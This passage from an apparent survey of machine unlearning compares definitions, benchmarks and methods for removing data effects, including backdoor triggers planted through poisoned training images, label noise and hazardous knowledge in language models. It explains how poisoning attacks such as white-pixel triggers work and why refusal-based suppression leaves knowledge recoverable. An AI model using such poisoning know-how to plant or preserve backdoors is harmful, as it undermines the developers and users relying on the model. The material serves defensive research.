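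Sometimes an unlearning method has too little information to determine what the retrained model would be. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) considers methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set, such as gradient ascent on the forget set. Two datasets can produce the same trained model but very different retrained models after the same deletion. For example, a "model" that reports the highest salary in its data gives 90,000 euros for a dataset with salaries of 90,000 and 80,000, and also for one with 90,000 and 30,000. If the top earner asks for deletion, retraining gives 80,000 in the first case and 30,000 in the second. Unless the trained model has memorised enough about the rest of the data, the method can't determine which result it should match.

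Using a model trained on D without B as the comparison also requires that B exist. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to behaviours that come from a well-defined part of the data. They exclude general abilities such as detecting the edges of objects in a photo, which a model can learn from almost any set of pictures. Some dangerous capabilities may be more like edge detection than like a backdoor. Bogen and colleagues note that the formulas of toxic molecules can be derived from high-school chemistry. A model trained without any of that chemistry would be safer in this respect, but hardly anyone would want it as the standard for a general-purpose assistant.

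A retrained model may also behave in ways that the person requesting the removal dislikes. It may invent an answer because it lacks the deleted facts, or answer correctly because another source in D∖S contains them. Yoon and colleagues accept both outcomes as correct unlearning. If the developer wants the model to decline the question in either case, that is a policy decision, and a retrained model is the wrong baseline for it.

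### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing the effect of training data from a model and suppressing certain content in its outputs, and argue that neither can substitute for the other.

Their example of removal without suppression is CommonCanvas, a text-to-image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data therefore contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet it responds to the prompt "Mickey Mouse" with a picture that resembles him. It could learn what he looks like from the licensed images, which include people's own photos from places such as Disney World. CommonCanvas is already the retrained model that an unlearning method would try to match when removing the copyrighted pictures. Those pictures are S, while B would have to include the holiday photos and perhaps pictures of other cartoon mice.

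Deleting a wider set of data also creates a problem, because it is unclear where to stop. For Spiderman, Bogen and colleagues ask whether to delete pictures of people in Halloween costumes as well. Someone who wanted to rule out every resemblance could go on to delete comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue.

Suppression without removal is more common in language models. A developer can train the model to refuse, or put a filter between the model and the user, while the knowledge needed to answer stays in the weights. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman must also be able to recognise him. Yoon and colleagues agree that suppression is often sufficient when the only concern is what users see, but they object to treating it as evidence that the data no longer influences the model.

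In their main example, a company trained its model without permission on solutions to mathematics problems generated by another company's leading language model. Suppose it must now undo this. It could train the model to refuse every problem in the unauthorised set, and a test on those problems would show complete forgetting. But the model might still be better at other mathematics because it had learned from the solutions. Under the retraining standard, the model must lose this skill too if a model retrained without the solutions would lack it. This standard is stricter than suppression here, and the company can apply it because it knows exactly which data to leave out.

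*SoK* sorts unlearning methods for language models by whether their designers intended removal or suppression. It suggests that data-protection law may demand removal, while suppressing outputs may be enough to keep harmful knowledge from users, depending on what those users can do. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, ranks the possible outcomes in three levels. At the lowest, the model stops producing the content under ordinary prompts, which is enough against outsiders who can only send such prompts. At the middle level, the knowledge inside the model is weaker but partly recoverable. At the highest, "true forgetting", the model behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set.

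The ladder is useful for thinking about access, but a model on the top rung can still produce unwanted content if the forget set doesn't cover everything that should be removed. CommonCanvas is on the top rung for the copyrighted pictures because it wasn't trained on them, yet a user can still get a picture of Mickey Mouse from it with an ordinary prompt.

### How high the error should be

Kurmanji and colleagues argued in 2023 that what counts as forgetting depends on the application. They wanted the error on the forgotten data to match the comparison model's for privacy, but to be as high as possible for bias. For wrong labels, they checked whether the model still confused the affected classes, including on photos it hadn't trained on.

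Their experiments show that the choice matters. They made a network forget some of the photos from one class in CIFAR-10, then ran a simple attack that tried to tell the deleted photos from photos the network had never seen. Guessing would be right half the time, and the attack was right 54.0% of the time on a retrained network and 65.3% on the original one. After SCRUB had pushed the error on the deleted photos as high as it could, the attack was right 78.0% of the time, so unlearning had exposed the photos more than leaving the network alone would have. Rewinding to a more moderate error lowered this to 58.7%.

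Matching the average error isn't always enough for privacy either. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) observes that researchers have largely overlooked how a retrained model behaves on forgotten examples, and uses that behaviour to build a stronger membership attack. Suppose a classifier has to forget the whole class "cat". A retrained model has no such label, so it gets every cat wrong, but it would probably call most of them dogs. An unlearned model that spread them evenly over dogs, ships and lorries would have the same error but still look different from the retrained model.

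For the other goals, "as high as possible" is a poor target for error on the forget set if taken literally. Error on the planted photos is measured against the attacker's labels, so a driving system makes an error whether it misreads a stickered stop sign as "yield" or correctly reads it as "stop". The test therefore has to count correct answers. In the hiring records, some of the women the managers rejected were presumably unqualified, and a model with maximal error on those records would accept all of them.

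On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge with four options each, a model that guesses at random gets about 25% right. A model that scores 5% must still have information about which answers are right, because guessing would not avoid the right answers so reliably. The sensible target is therefore the score expected from guessing.

Triantafillou and colleagues describe the aim of concept-level unlearning roughly as a model that predicts the examples in S no better than one that never trained on the concept. That is a one-sided test, while privacy needs a two-sided one. Their formal definition, however, requires the unlearned model to be indistinguishable from the reference, which is two-sided and seems stricter than most safety goals need. A model that is slightly worse at designing viruses than one that never read about them is acceptable, provided that it can still do the harmless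 work people want from it.

### Why a passed membership test says little about harm

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on particular data. It is an established test for untraining, but Triantafillou and colleagues consider it the wrong test for removing dangerous behaviour, because attackers in that setting want the behaviour itself. A malicious user who wants help with a weapon doesn't care which papers the model learned from, and someone who planted a backdoor wants its trigger, such as a sticker, to keep working.

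The stop signs show how misleading it can be. Suppose the developer finds 100 of the 300 planted photos and retrains without them. A tester then runs a membership attack, comparing the 100 deleted photos with new photos of stickered stop signs that were never in the data. The model classifies both groups as speed limit signs with about the same confidence, because it learned to do so from the remaining 200 photos. The attack can't tell the groups apart, so the model passes because its backdoor still works on every stickered sign, including new ones.

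Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that a membership attack on examples of the same behaviour outside the forget set may well succeed, which would reveal the problem. A simpler test would be to put stickers on some new stop signs and see what the model does.

A model can also fail the membership test without being dangerous. If it classifies every stickered sign correctly but has unusually low confidence on the deleted photos, an attacker may be able to identify them as deleted training data. That would be a privacy breach if the deleted data were medical records, but it hardly matters for planted photos of stop signs.

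### What four benchmarks measure

Most papers on unlearning in language models report scores on a few shared benchmarks, which were designed around different reference models.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each with the help of GPT-4, and fine-tuned language models on them. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models. Because the authors are fictitious, the models can't have learned about them before fine-tuning, so Maini and colleagues could build a reference model with little compute by repeating only the fine-tuning without the authors to be forgotten.

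The comparison between a model and the reference model uses a truth ratio for each question. This is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right answer, with an adjustment for length. For example, if the question is which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, the right answer is historical fiction and a wrong one is romance. If the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and the wrong ones average 0.1, the ratio is 0.25. For a model that doesn't know the answer, it should be nearer 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the ratios from the two models by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The resulting p-value is the "forget quality" score, and high values count as good.

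None of the four methods Maini and colleagues tried reached a p-value of 0.05 when forgetting 2 authors. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) later reported 0.99 on the same task. A high p-value means the test found no difference, which is more likely with little data. Two authors have only 40 questions between them, so the distributions can differ by about 30 percentage points before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the limit is about 10 points.

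TOFU therefore tests for untraining. Maini and colleagues say they left out the removal of bad behaviour, which they regard as a matter of aligning models with human values. Yoon and colleagues complain that several later papers use TOFU without its reference model and only count how rarely the right answers appear. This is a mistake because a model that has never encountered TOFU's invented authors does not score zero. In the original data, the language model Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 out of 1 before training on them and 0.98 afterwards on ROUGE, a measure of how many words an answer shares with the correct one. A model whose score fell to zero would be less like one that had never encountered the authors than a model whose score stopped at 0.36.

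*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) mixes two standards in its tests of unlearning on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It states that an unlearned model should score about the same as a retrained one on any measure, and its privacy test follows this principle. The test takes a membership attack's success on the unlearned model, subtracts its success on the retrained model, and divides the result by its success on the retrained model. Zero is ideal, and a large positive or negative value is bad. But for reproducing the text and answering questions about it, *MUSE* treats lower scores as better.

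On the news articles, the retrained model scored 20.8 for reproducing the text and 33.1 for answering questions. Gradient ascent ruined the model, but only the test on retained articles showed this, with a score of 0 for answering questions about them. Its scores on the first two measures were also 0, which looks like perfect forgetting. On the privacy test, it came closest of the eight methods to the retrained model, probably because a ruined model responds to deleted and unseen articles in the same way.

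*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can be made to forget 200 famous people, including Stephen King. It supplies no forget set or retain set, because finding every training document that contributed to a model's knowledge of a famous person would be practically impossible, and it has no retrained model for comparison. The benchmark has an average of about 66 questions per person, some written to trick the model into answering. A method does well if the model fails these questions but still answers questions about related people and subjects. Jin and colleagues also run membership inference attacks and count a high loss on text about the person as a success, whereas Lee and colleagues would count an abnormally high loss as a privacy leak. A developer who reports that a method "does well on membership inference" therefore has to say which criterion they used.

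WMDP has no retrained reference either. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures whether a model correctly answers fewer of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security while keeping its scores on general tests. The assumed attacker is a malicious user who tries to get past the model's refusals. The implied standard is a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge and is otherwise unchanged, whether or not any training data could produce such a model. Yoon and colleagues classify both WMDP and RWKU as tests of suppression. That seems right for the scores themselves, since a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model has lost the knowledge needed for the right one.

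### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for retrain equivalence with an exactly specified forget set, and to call other goals by names such as suppression, editing or refusal. Triantafillou and colleagues want nearly the reverse, renaming that guarantee "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole behaviour. If both proposals caught on, a paper's claim of "successful unlearning" could mean either retrain equivalence or the removal of a behaviour, which readers need to distinguish.

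This confusion already affects how researchers interpret results. Some have found that after gradient ascent, or a gentler related method called negative preference optimisation, a language model stops giving the answer it was supposed to forget but gives the same information in other words. Triantafillou and colleagues ask whether this is a failure of the method. It clearly is if the aim was to remove the information, but it may not be if the aim was to undo training on one particular sentence.

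One objection is that researchers already speak of "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues reply that it is unclear whether these terms describe the method or the outcome. A developer who gives ten examples to an unlearning algorithm may change nothing, remove the influence of those ten, or remove an entire concept, and could call all three "data unlearning". They answer the suggestion that each paper could define its own problem by arguing that a shared vocabulary would make it easier to compare methods and to see which questions nobody has studied. Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, as long as the qualifier also specifies what counts as evidence.

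The dispute over names is also a disagreement about how to divide the subject. Yoon and colleagues contrast deletion defined by a dataset with control of behaviour defined by a policy. The spam filter doesn't fit either category well, because its operator can't list all the false labels, but whether a label is false is a question of fact, not policy. A filter trained without any of the thousand false labels is a definite reference, even though nobody can currently build it. Triantafillou and colleagues' distinction fits this case better, and it fits backdoors for the same reason. Yoon and colleagues' distinction works better for dangerous capabilities, because someone has to decide what the model may know, and B may not exist.

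Kurmanji and colleagues' point holds under either vocabulary, since the purpose of a removal determines which error is right. Bogen and colleagues go further and doubt that any general claim about unlearning will hold across fields as different as copyright, privacy and safety. They want researchers to test each method against the requirements of its field, and they warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X".

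### Answers for five goals

The answers in the table below are starting points for a specification. Two of them depend on the case, because false labels may or may not come from an attacker, and a malicious user can do far more with a model whose weights are public.

| Goal | What should go | Reference model | Error on the forget set | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The listed examples, S | Trained on D without S | Match the reference, neither lower nor higher | Someone testing whether a person's data were used |
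| Wrong labels | The effect of all false labels, found or not | Trained on D without B, or with the labels corrected | High against the false labels, low against the true ones | Often nobody; sometimes whoever planted the labels |
| Backdoor | The trigger's effect on any input | Trained on D without B | High against the attacker's labels, low against the true ones | An attacker who knows the trigger |
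| Bias | Unequal treatment of equally qualified people | Often none that deletion can produce; a stated standard of fairness instead | Not informative alone; compare errors between groups | Usually nobody; the harm arises in ordinary use |
| Dangerous capability | Whatever the policy forbids | A model that never had the capability, usually through a stand-in | As high as ignorance would produce, such as 75% with four options | A malicious user, with prompts alone or with the weights |

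## Correcting wrong labels and noise when only some are found

For the spam filter, the reference that Triantafillou and colleagues propose is a model trained on D without B, but the operator has found only a hundred of the thousand false labels in B. The share found is the discovery rate:

ρ = |S| / |B|

The bars stand for the number of examples in each set, so the operator's ρ is 0.1. Corrective unlearning means repairing a model when ρ may be well below 1. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* and ran the experiment that most later work builds on.

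### Why retraining stops being the ideal

When only some of the bad examples have been found (ρ < 1), a model retrained without them learns the error again from the rest. More computing power doesn't help, because even this slow, exact procedure produces the wrong model. Goel and colleagues therefore describe deletion for privacy as a computational problem and say that corrective unlearning adds a statistical one. The developer has to use the bad examples already found to infer how the undiscovered ones affected the model.

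A developer could use the known bad examples to find the others and then retrain. Goel and colleagues expect this to work if many bad examples are known and the fault is easy to spot. Results from learning theory suggest that it may be impossible if few are known and the fault is hard to detect in data with many dimensions. In Goel and colleagues' main trigger experiment on small photos, S has at most 500 images, and each image has 3,072 numbers.

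How well a repair works also depends on how the developer found S. Goel and colleagues assume that S is a random sample of B, which holds if somebody carefully checks a random sample of all the training data. Such a check also gives an estimate of ρ, which the developer otherwise doesn't know. If an inspector checks 5,000 of 50,000 photos and finds 50 bad ones, there are probably about 500 in total (roughly 360 to 640, allowing for chance), so ρ is about 0.1. An automatic detector that catches only the crudest errors gives no such estimate, and a repair based on the errors it caught may miss the subtler ones.

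### Two accuracies instead of one comparison

Goel and colleagues judge a repair by how it changes the model's performance on affected inputs and on all others. An input is affected if the bad data make the model perform worse on it, whether or not that input was in the training data.

corrected accuracy(ρ) = P(repaired model gives the true label | the input is affected)

retained accuracy(ρ) = P(repaired model gives the true label | the input is not affected)

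In the stop sign example, the affected inputs are all photos with a yellow sticker. Researchers can compare methods by giving each one 10% of B, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and plotting both accuracies against ρ. The target is the accuracy that retraining achieves at ρ = 1, and a good method gets close to it at a low ρ. Goel and colleagues suggest measuring, for example, how large ρ must be for corrected accuracy to reach 90% of the target.

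Deleting a person's accurate data usually makes a model slightly worse, whereas removing bad data should make it better on the affected inputs. Answering those inputs at random is therefore not enough, because the model has forgotten the false labels without learning the correct ones.

Sometimes the developer can't tell which inputs are affected. An attacker may hide the true target of an attack or try to lower accuracy everywhere, and then there is no clear way to divide the test data into affected and unaffected inputs.

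### Five methods with an incomplete list

The experiment used two kinds of bad data. The first came from BadNet, a standard backdoor attack. Goel and colleagues altered 1% of the training images in each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PCam, a collection of lymph node scans labelled by whether they show cancer that has spread. They turned 0.3% of each image's pixels white in the bottom right corner, about three pixels in a small photo, and changed its label to class zero, which is "airplane" in CIFAR-10.

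The other was the interclass confusion test, which changes only labels. It swaps the labels of half the images in one class with those of half the images in another. Goel and colleagues confused cats with dogs in CIFAR-10, which affected 10% of the training data, and maples with oaks in CIFAR-100, which affected 1%. This resembles the errors annotators make when they misread their instructions.

They then gave five methods between 10% and 100% of the bad data, in steps of ten points, and measured accuracy on new images, repeating each experiment with three random seeds. Besides retraining and SCRUB, they tested three other methods. Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate an untrained network on S and the original model on everything else. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that are unusually important for S, without any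 training. The last two columns of the table give the change in retained accuracy on CIFAR-10 after unlearning the trigger, and the average running time.

| Method | White-pixel trigger | Confused labels | Retained accuracy, points | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without S | No gain until over 80% found | Improves steadily with ρ | +0.75 | 49.9 |
| Fine-tuning | Poor until most found | Better than SCRUB | +0.97 | 10.5 |
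| SCRUB | Poor, but better than fine-tuning | Worse than fine-tuning | +0.69 | 16.9 |
| Bad Teacher | Poor | Poor | +0.29 | 33.2 |
| SSD | Works with 10% found | No improvement | −8.94 | 1.8 |

The result for retraining is the most important because retraining was supposed to be the gold standard. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so poisoning 1% means 500 poisoned images. If a developer finds and removes 400 of them, 100 remain among 49,600, or 0.2%. Goel and colleagues saw similar trends in networks trained with only 100 poisoned images from the start, so 100 are evidently enough for a network to learn the trigger. They report that retraining brought no improvement when less than 80% of the poisoned images were found, and even 80% was not enough.

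SCRUB did much better on PCam, which has only two labels, so moving away from a false label means moving towards the true one. With ten classes, a model that no longer labels a stickered frog as an airplane may label it as a ship instead. The other methods performed on PCam as they had on the photos, with SSD again working at a low ρ.

SSD can remove a trigger when a developer has found only a tenth of the poisoned data. But it substantially reduced accuracy on ordinary images, by almost nine points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 points on CIFAR-100. No method handled both kinds of bad data well when 80% or less of it had been found.

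### Why shrinking a few weights removes a trigger

SSD estimates how important each weight is for a set of examples by measuring how sensitive the loss on those examples is to that weight. It computes this once for the forget set and once for the whole training data, and divides:

r = importance for S / importance for D

If r exceeds a threshold t, SSD changes the weight as follows, and otherwise it leaves the weight alone:

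new weight = old weight × min(λ/r, 1)

The developer chooses t, which determines how many weights change, and λ, which determines how much they change. With t = 100 and λ = 1, a weight of 0.4 with a ratio of 800 shrinks to 0.0005, while a weight with a ratio of 60 does not change.

In the network with the white-pixel trigger, Goel and colleagues found a few weights with ratios around 800. These presumably connect the white pixels to the label "airplane" and do little else. Shrinking them disables the trigger for every image that carries it, including poisoned images nobody has found. The undiscovered poison does little to prevent this shrinking, because it makes up less than 1% of the data over which SSD averages the importance for D.

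In the network with confused labels, no ratio reached 200. Goel and colleagues conclude that the confusion is spread over many weights, which the network also needs for other things. That leaves no small group of weights that SSD could shrink to separate cats from dogs again without damaging the rest.

### Tuning without the correct labels

SSD worked only with well-chosen settings, which are hard to find. If a developer picks the version with the best overall accuracy, it may still respond to the trigger, because images with the trigger are rare in ordinary test data. Measuring corrected accuracy requires the true labels of affected images, which the developer may not have. Goel and colleagues therefore used an equally weighted average of accuracy on a validation set and the share of S on which the model's prediction has changed, neither of which requires corrected labels.

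*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) points out two flaws in this rule. About one in ten poisoned CIFAR-10 images really is an airplane, so the attacker's label is correct by accident. A perfectly repaired model would still call these images airplanes, but the rule gives a higher score to a model that doesn't. Only damaging the model can produce that higher score, and Schoepf and colleagues suspect that this caused some of SSD's large losses.

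The other flaw is that accuracy on the retain set can fall when the model improves, because the set still contains undiscovered poison. If 450 poisoned images remain, a perfect repair makes the model disagree with the attacker's label on about 405 of them. Measured accuracy then falls by about 0.8 points, and the developer can't distinguish this drop from real damage.

Potion replaces the rule with a gradual search that looks only at S:

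1. Measure how often the original model gives the images in S their recorded, mostly false labels.
2. Apply a mild version of SSD, with a threshold so high that very few weights change.
3. Measure agreement with the recorded labels again. If it is still above 20% of its original value, go back to the original model and repeat with a lower threshold.
4. Stop at the first version that falls below 20%.

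The search works because a trigger tends to disappear suddenly, while serious damage to the rest of the model mostly begins later. The 20% stopping level allows for the tenth of the images whose labels are correct by chance. Schoepf and colleagues found that stopping levels below about 10% damaged the model, while levels of 50% or more could leave the trigger partly intact.

Potion also changes how SSD estimates importance. If the estimate for D is wrongly close to zero, the ratio becomes very large, and SSD shrinks a weight the model needs. Potion instead measures how strongly each weight affects the overall size of the model's output, without squaring that size as an earlier variant did, which produces fewer extreme values.

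The repeated trigger tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 0.2%, 1% and 2% of the data poisoned. Potion's corrected accuracy averaged 93.7% of what retraining achieves when all the poisoned data is identified, compared with 83.4% for SSD, 40.7% for retraining after removing only the known poison and 18.2% for no repair. Ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 1.41 points with Potion and 5.68 with SSD. On CIFAR-10, Potion's whole search took about 11 seconds, while retraining took 141.

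Potion still reached 68% when given one poisoned image, but results varied with the trigger and the dataset. On a larger type of network, it reached 80.8% against a faint wave pattern laid over the whole image, and 70.8% against white pixels on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Potion achieved nothing with a single example when the trigger moved from corner to corner.

Newatia and colleagues report that, in a CIFAR-10 test, RELOAD also removed the trigger when the developer knew of only 10 of the 100 poisoned images. This is surprising because RELOAD ends by training on the retain set, which still contains the other 90, and fine-tuning failed that way in the 2024 experiment. In their CIFAR-100 trigger tests, Bad Teacher did better than RELOAD but required much more computation. Bad Teacher had performed poorly for Goel and colleagues, so the ranking of methods may depend on details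 of the set-up. Approximate methods also fail against some attacks even at ρ = 1.

### Errors that spread and errors that stay put

SSD and Potion work on triggers but fail on confused labels, while retraining helps gradually with confused labels and hardly at all with triggers. The discovery rate alone can't explain this difference. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) adds a second dimension, statistical regularity, which is how much the bad examples resemble one another.

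A consistency score measures an example's regularity by how accurately a model predicts the example's recorded label after training on other examples. Random label errors have low regularity. If somebody labels one frog "ship" and one horse "cat", a model can reproduce these labels only by memorising the two photos. Poisoned images have high regularity because they share a trigger and a label, so a model trained on some of them will predict the false label of another.

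The damage done by undiscovered bad examples depends on whether they share a pattern. Suppose a developer finds 500 of 1,000 bad photos in a training set and retrains without them. If the errors are random, the model learns 500 wrong answers from the rest, but the damage is mostly limited to those photos, so the developer has removed about half of it. If all 1,000 photos share a trigger, the model learns it just as well from the remaining 500 and still misreads every image that contains it.

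Experiments with random errors fit this account. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, de Santana and Cordeiro (2026) gave random labels to 20%, 50% or 80% of the images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then used between a quarter and all of the wrongly labelled images as the forget set. With each of the three methods they tested this way, including fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily with the share of wrong labels found, and even finding a quarter brought a substantial gain. The operator of a spam filter can therefore expect some benefit from every false label found if the errors are randomly scattered, but should expect less if the filter has learned from false labels on newsletters.

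The same researchers tested Food-101N, a collection of 310,009 food photos from the web, about 20% of them wrongly labelled. It comes with a list of suspect photos, which they used as the forget set. Accuracy was 71.3% before the repair and 74.2% after retraining, which took 422 minutes. Random labelling gives each photo in the forget set a random label, then briefly trains the model on these photos together with the retain set. It reached 73.1% in 41 minutes. Fine-tuning reached 72.8%. These are single runs, so the small gap between random labelling and fine-tuning means little.

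### Moving the error into spare units

REM is a single method intended to handle all combinations of discovery rate and regularity. Training on the retain set brings a regular error back, but methods that never use the retain set tend to leave the model performing poorly. REM therefore uses the retain set but aims to control where the network stores the error.

1. Expand: add new units with random weights to the layers of the trained network.
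2. Remove: use negative preference optimisation, the gentler relative of gradient ascent, to make the original part of the network stop giving the images in S their recorded labels. Stop when it does so for fewer than 20%.
3. Repair and redirect: train the enlarged network on all the data, including S. Every image passes through the whole original part and through a subset of the new units. All images in S share one subset, while every other image gets its own random subset. Meanwhile, keep applying the removal step to the original part.
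4. Drop: delete the new units.

Because the known bad images share a subset of units, those units learn what the images have in common and carry the error, so the original part is less likely to relearn it. An undiscovered poisoned image has its own random subset, which partly overlaps with the shared one. In a test where REM was given half the poisoned images, the original part initially gave 99.0% of all the poisoned images the attacker's label. After five rounds of unlearning, this fell to about 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

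Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted images, averaging results over ten discovery rates and three kinds of error: random label swaps, confused classes and the white-pixel trigger. "Healed" is the percentage of corrupted training images that the model assigns their true label, and "utility" is its accuracy on clean test images. They multiplied the two for each run and then averaged the products, so a method that ruins the model can't get a good score.

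| Method | Healed | Utility | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 64.8 | 87.6 | 56.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 | 55.5 |
| Retraining without S | 53.6 | 90.5 | 48.5 |
| SCRUB | 47.1 | 90.7 | 42.7 |
| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 | 36.2 |
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 | 31.7 |

Potion's low score comes mainly from the less regular errors, where it searches for a small group of responsible weights that doesn't exist and ruins the model in the process. This makes it risky to use when a developer doesn't know what kind of error the data contain.

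These figures are for a network with half the usual capacity, which has less room to memorise errors. With the full-size network, REM scored 59.7 and retraining 40.4, so REM still led but was further from a complete repair. "Healed" also refers to the corrupted training images, whereas Goel and colleagues tested new images. The two tests give nearly the same result for a trigger but not for random swaps, because a model can keep a false label for one particular frog and still recognise other frogs. For random swaps, a developer who only cares about new photos should therefore give more weight to utility.

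In tests on house numbers with a different type of network, REM scored 73.3, gradient ascent 67.1 and retraining 56.4. All the experiments used image classifiers, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for a language model.

### When the training data are gone

Potion and REM both need examples of the bad data, and REM also needs the rest of the training data. A developer who downloaded a finished model has neither. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called CUTS for this situation. Instead of a forget set, CUTS uses a small proxy set of other images that the developer corrupts in the same way. To imitate a trigger, the developer adds it to new photos and gives them the attacker's label. To imitate random label noise, the developer gives new photos random labels. The discovery rate no longer matters, but the developer must know what kind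 of error to imitate.

CUTS first makes the model worse. It trains the model further on the proxy set, records how each weight changes, and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

repaired weights = w − c · (w_proxy − w)

Here w is the original weights and w_proxy is the weights after training on the proxy set. If a weight rises from 0.50 to 0.53 and c is 2, the repaired weight is 0.44. The method assumes that learning from clean data and learning from bad data make roughly separate changes to the weights, so the bad change can be subtracted.

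The number c has to be chosen without clean labels. For a trigger, CUTS takes the smallest c at which at most 1% of the proxy images still get the attacker's label. Random label noise has no such target, so Mozafari and colleagues use the fact that it blurs the boundaries between classes inside the network. For each proxy image, they find the images that the network represents most similarly and count how many get the same predicted label. They choose the c with the highest agreement, with a penalty if the model predicts too few different classes, because a model that gave every image the same label would have perfect agreement.

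The success of CUTS depended heavily on the starting network. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, a network pretrained at large scale on other images reached 76.2% accuracy. CUTS raised this to 95.5%, closing about 87% of the gap to the 98.5% achieved by training on clean data alone. In a smaller network with random starting weights, the same noise left accuracy at 60.0%. CUTS raised it only to 65.8%, about a fifth of the way to the 87.4% possible with clean data. Mozafari and colleagues think that extensive pretraining keeps the contributions of clean and corrupt data more separate.

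For white-pixel triggers, each method's score was its accuracy multiplied by the share of triggered images that no longer get the attacker's label. CUTS averaged 90.3 out of 100 and Potion 54.5. Part of the difference comes from the test, which poisoned up to 20% of the training data. Potion's designers had tested it with only 2% poisoned, and on CIFAR-10 it left accuracy at about 10% when a tenth or more of the data was poisoned.

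On Clothing1M, a collection with real labelling errors, CUTS improved accuracy only from 66.4% to 69.3%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of correctly labelled images, a thousand, reached 71.6%. The pattern of errors was unknown, so CUTS treated them as random noise. Fine-tuning is probably the better repair for wrong labels if a developer can pay people to label a thousand images correctly. In the trigger tests, however, fine-tuning on clean images left the attack working every time.

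### Discarding useful examples

The lists so far have been too short, but a list can also include examples that the model would be better off keeping, even if every label on it is wrong. De Santana and Cordeiro replaced part of CIFAR-10 with randomly labeled pictures from CIFAR-100, such as maple trees, that belong to none of the ten classes. When these pictures made up 60% of the images, the original model was 95.1% accurate, while a model retrained without them was 91.0% accurate. The CIFAR-100 pictures didn't train the model to mislabel real cats or ships, and it apparently still learned something about images in general from them. De Santana and Cordeiro conclude that in this case a retrained model is a poor target even at ρ = 1.

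They report a larger gap, from 89.3% before retraining to 75.6% after, for a mixture of 30% intruders and 30% wrongly labelled CIFAR-10 images. That figure is hard to explain. Removing all the bad images leaves about 20,000 good ones in both cases, so retraining should give similar results. The comparison with intruders alone is safer evidence.

A detector can also flag clean examples by mistake, and there is very little evidence on this problem. Goel and colleagues named it as an open question in 2024, and de Santana and Cordeiro still listed it as untested in 2026. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) studies forget sets whose texts are incomplete, reworded by a language model or watermarked, but those texts still concern what the developer wants to remove.

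The harm from mistakenly flagging a correctly labelled example should depend on the method. Retraining and fine-tuning only lose the example, which matters little for a typical cat photo but more for one of two photos of a rare bird. Gradient ascent and SCRUB push the model away from the correct answer, and random labelling teaches it a wrong one, so these methods can create new errors.

Potion's stopping rule is also vulnerable to clean images flagged by mistake. Suppose a detector flags 50 images, of which 35 carry the trigger and 15 are clean. A perfectly repaired model still gives the recorded labels to the 15 clean images and to the three or four poisoned images that really are airplanes. Agreement is then about 37%, but the search continues until it falls below 20%, which requires making the model misclassify clean images. With ten classes, this starts to happen once about one in nine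 flagged images is clean. A developer who suspects false flags can check the forget set by hand before the repair, which is feasible with 50 images, or estimate the share of clean images and raise the stopping threshold to match.

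## Removing a backdoor

Suppose a developer repairs the driving system, and it still reads stop signs with yellow stickers as speed limits. The developer may have missed some of the planted photos, and the repaired model learned the trigger from those. The developer then has to find more of them or use a method that works without them. Or the list of planted photos may have been complete, but the developer used a quick unlearning method that doesn't achieve what retraining would have. In that case, retraining will work.

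### Tracing the poison from one misread sign

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) reports, as Goel and colleagues did, that retraining fails when most of the poisoned images are undiscovered. Networks retrained without the 10% of poisoned images that were known still gave triggered images the attacker's label 76% to 100% of the time.

One response is to complete the list. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from a single input that the deployed model gets wrong, such as one stickered stop sign, and don't need any known poisoned photo. Their method works like this:

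1. For every training photo, compute an influence score, which estimates how much the photo contributed to the wrong prediction.
2. Give the misread photo a random label, then blur it, rotate it or change its colours, and compute the scores again.
3. Repeat this with many different alterations.
4. Flag the training photos whose scores drop sharply almost every time.

A planted photo influences the misreading because it links the sticker to the false label. The alterations break that link, so the photo's score drops sharply. The scores of clean photos don't consistently drop this way. In tests with three attacks on small photos, retraining without the flagged photos removed the backdoor with little loss of accuracy.

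These tests also give some evidence about what happens when clean photos are flagged by mistake. SCRUB and SSD lost a lot of accuracy when many of the flagged photos were clean, while retraining and fine-tuning still worked well.

### Complete lists and incomplete repairs

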